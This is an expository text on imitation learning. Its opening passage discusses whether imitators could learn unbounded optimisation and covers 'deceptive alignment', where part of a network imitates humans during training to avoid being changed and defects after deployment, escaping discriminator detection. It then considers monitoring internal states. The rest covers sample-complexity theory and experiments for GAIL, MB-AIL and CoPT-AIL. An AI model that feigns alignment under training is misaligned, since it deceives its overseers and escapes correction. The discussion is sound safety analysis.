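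The online post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, which includes planning. However, the model might learn a different planner from the human one. In a version of this argument that Cohen and Hutter attribute to Krueger (2019), "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a learner that favours simple rules may adopt the first. The two rules could agree on every demonstration but differ greatly when the imitator has more power than any person in the demonstrations.

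Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator must account for its whole dataset. A rule that follows human habits in most situations and optimises without limit in a few is more complicated than one that follows human habits throughout. They also think the argument uses "competence" in two senses. People who plan carefully do not first take over the world to make sure they succeed, so even their most careful work is evidence against the dangerous rule.

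This reply is strong for situations like those in the data. It is weaker for situations that no person has faced, because the data don't directly show what a person would do in them. For those situations, Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on which rule the learner finds simpler, and nobody can yet measure that for a large neural network.

They also answer a second objection, known as *deceptive alignment*. Part of the network might pursue its own goal, imitating people during training only to avoid being changed, and then stop imitating them after deployment. A discriminator could not detect this during training, because the outputs would be the same as an honest imitator's.

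Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that a network trained to imitate people would contain a scheming part. First, predicting human actions doesn't require any part of the network to model its choices as affecting the outside world, since it never observes such an effect. Second, a scheming part would need another part to work out what a person would do, and would then only have to approve the answer. A constant could do the same, so training should replace the scheming part or put it to better use. They accept that the second reason is not conclusive.

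Both reasons are less convincing for adversarial imitation. A GAIL policy gets feedback on the effects of its actions through the rewards that follow. Predicting how its actions change later states can increase those rewards, so training encourages the kind of model that Cohen and Hutter consider unnecessary for a supervised imitator. They distinguish imitators from reinforcement learners, which choose actions for their reward. GAIL belongs partly to both groups, since its target is human behaviour but its policy learns by maximising a reward.

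A discriminator with access to the imitator's internal states might detect a harmful plan before the imitator acts on it. The argument is that if the discriminator is at least as capable as the imitator, noticing a bad plan should be no harder than inventing it. But human demonstrations don't come with network activations to compare against, so the discriminator would have to interpret the plan and judge whether a person would make it. That is a different task from telling two sets of samples apart.

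### Does adversarial imitation need fewer demonstrations?

Separate theoretical work studies how much data imitation requires. The *sample complexity* of a method is the number of demonstrations or trials it needs to guarantee a policy whose total reward is within ε of the expert's. The original case for GAIL was that errors compound in behavioural cloning, so it should need many more demonstrations on long tasks.

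Foster and colleagues weakened that case with the analysis of cloning described earlier. They also proved that letting the learner consult the expert during its own trials can't improve on cloning in general, even in easy environments, unless the set of possible policies has special structure. This result doesn't settle the comparison with GAIL, because the learner in their theorem can consult the expert, as in DAgger, while GAIL runs its trials without the expert.

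*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) addresses GAIL's situation more directly. Its method, MB-AIL, learns a reward that separates the expert from the agent's past policies, and learns a model of the environment from the agent's trials. It then plans with the most favourable model that fits the data, which encourages exploration.

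The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates the learner has to choose from, which are policies in cloning and rewards in adversarial imitation. If few rewards are plausible but each leads to complicated behaviour, there is less to learn from the expert in adversarial imitation than in cloning. With only one possible reward, adversarial imitation requires no demonstrations, because the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

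When the environment is random, an adversarial method can need more recordings than cloning. Suppose there is a gap in the traffic in half of all merges, and the driver always accelerates if there is a gap and waits otherwise. Cloning could learn this rule from one example of each. An adversarial method also has to match how often the driver accelerates. In 100 recordings there might by chance be 55 gaps, and the target would then be 55 per cent, although the true figure is 50. This kind of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings.

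The table applies the bounds to an example with e²⁰ possible policies (about 485 million), e¹⁰ possible rewards (about 22,000), an ε of 0.01 and a variance of 0.2 in total reward wherever anything is random. The calculation leaves out constants and smaller terms, so only the ratios are meaningful.

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies its actions | Random or predictable | 40,000 | 20,000 |
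| Always acts the same way | Random | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Always acts the same way | Predictable | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Adversarial imitation needs half as many demonstrations as cloning in the first and last rows, because the set of rewards in the example is simpler than the set of policies. In the middle row it needs ten times as many. Under the theory, cloning is therefore the better choice when a consistent expert follows a simple rule in an unpredictable environment, and adversarial imitation is better when the reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces.

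The bounds assume that the true reward, the true environment and a suitable policy are all among the candidates, that total reward stays between 0 and 1, and that the computer can solve a difficult planning problem at every round. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that MB-AIL uses nearly as few trials as possible when demonstrations are scarce. The number of demonstrations it needs is still higher than the minimum they can prove any method needs.

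They also built a practical version of MB-AIL with neural networks and tested it with 64 demonstrations and three training runs per task. On Humanoid, MB-AIL scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for cloning. On Hopper the scores were much closer, with 3,451 for MB-AIL, 3,212 for GAIL and 2,857 for cloning. The Humanoid result shows that a learned model can help a great deal, but it may understate how well GAIL can perform, because GAIL did much better on a simulated humanoid in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

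### Why a cloned policy is a poor head start by itself

If cloning takes fewer resources than adversarial training, a designer could clone the expert first and then continue with GAIL. Several earlier studies found that this saves little, because the policy gets worse soon after adversarial training begins. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating the error into one part from the initial policy and another from the initial reward. Cloning reduces only the first part. The reward still starts at random, so the cloned policy begins adversarial training on a meaningless reward.

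Xu and colleagues' method, CoPT-AIL, starts the reward at log π(a|s), where π is the cloned policy, so the starting reward needs no further training. As in AIRL, the logarithm of the expert's action probability can stand in for the true reward in the original environment. Xu and colleagues show that the difference in total reward between any two policies is the same under either reward.

Xu and colleagues prove a better bound than an earlier one for adversarial imitation without pretraining, but only under restrictive conditions. The problem must have a finite list of states and actions, and the expert must fit the maximum-entropy assumption described earlier. There must also be enough demonstrations. Leaving out constants, the required number is

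C · H · √(states × actions) / K

H is the length of the task, K the number of training rounds, and C the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit any state at the same step. With 10,000 state-action pairs, 100 steps, 1,000 rounds and a C of 10, the guarantee requires 100 demonstrations. But C can be very large when the clone drifts, so the guarantee is weakest where cloning has gone most wrong. If, at some step, the clone is stopped on the slip road in 10 per cent of episodes and the driver in one in a million, C is at least 100,000 and the requirement rises to at least a million demonstrations.

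The experiments used eight simulated control tasks, with experts trained by reinforcement learning and three runs per task. CoPT-AIL learned at least as quickly as the earlier methods on all eight. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. The same pattern appeared in GAD's language-model experiments, where skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more harm than skipping the student's.

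### When trials in the environment still help

These results don't support a general claim that adversarial imitation beats cloning. Foster and colleagues' guarantees for cloning assume that the network can represent the expert's rule exactly. When it can't, the learner has to trade some mistakes for others, and the recordings alone don't show which ones have serious consequences. A small network might copy the driver's steering perfectly on straight road and badly near the end of the slip road, though errors on the straight road would be safer. Trials in the environment can reveal that difference. Foster and colleagues list such limits on representation, along with exploration, as reasons interaction can help learners that query the expert.

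Interaction can also help when the policy needs a separate rule for each time step. Cloning then has to learn each rule from only a small share of the data, and its worst-case error again grows with the square of the task's length. If the expert can easily recover from a single mistake, a learner that can query the expert avoids this growth.

There are two further reasons for trials. Simchowitz and colleagues found exponential error with continuous actions, and when recordings don't include actions, plain cloning has no actions to predict. In both cases, the advantage of trials comes from seeing where the policy leads. A discriminator is one way to turn that information into a reward, but the theorems don't show it is the best.
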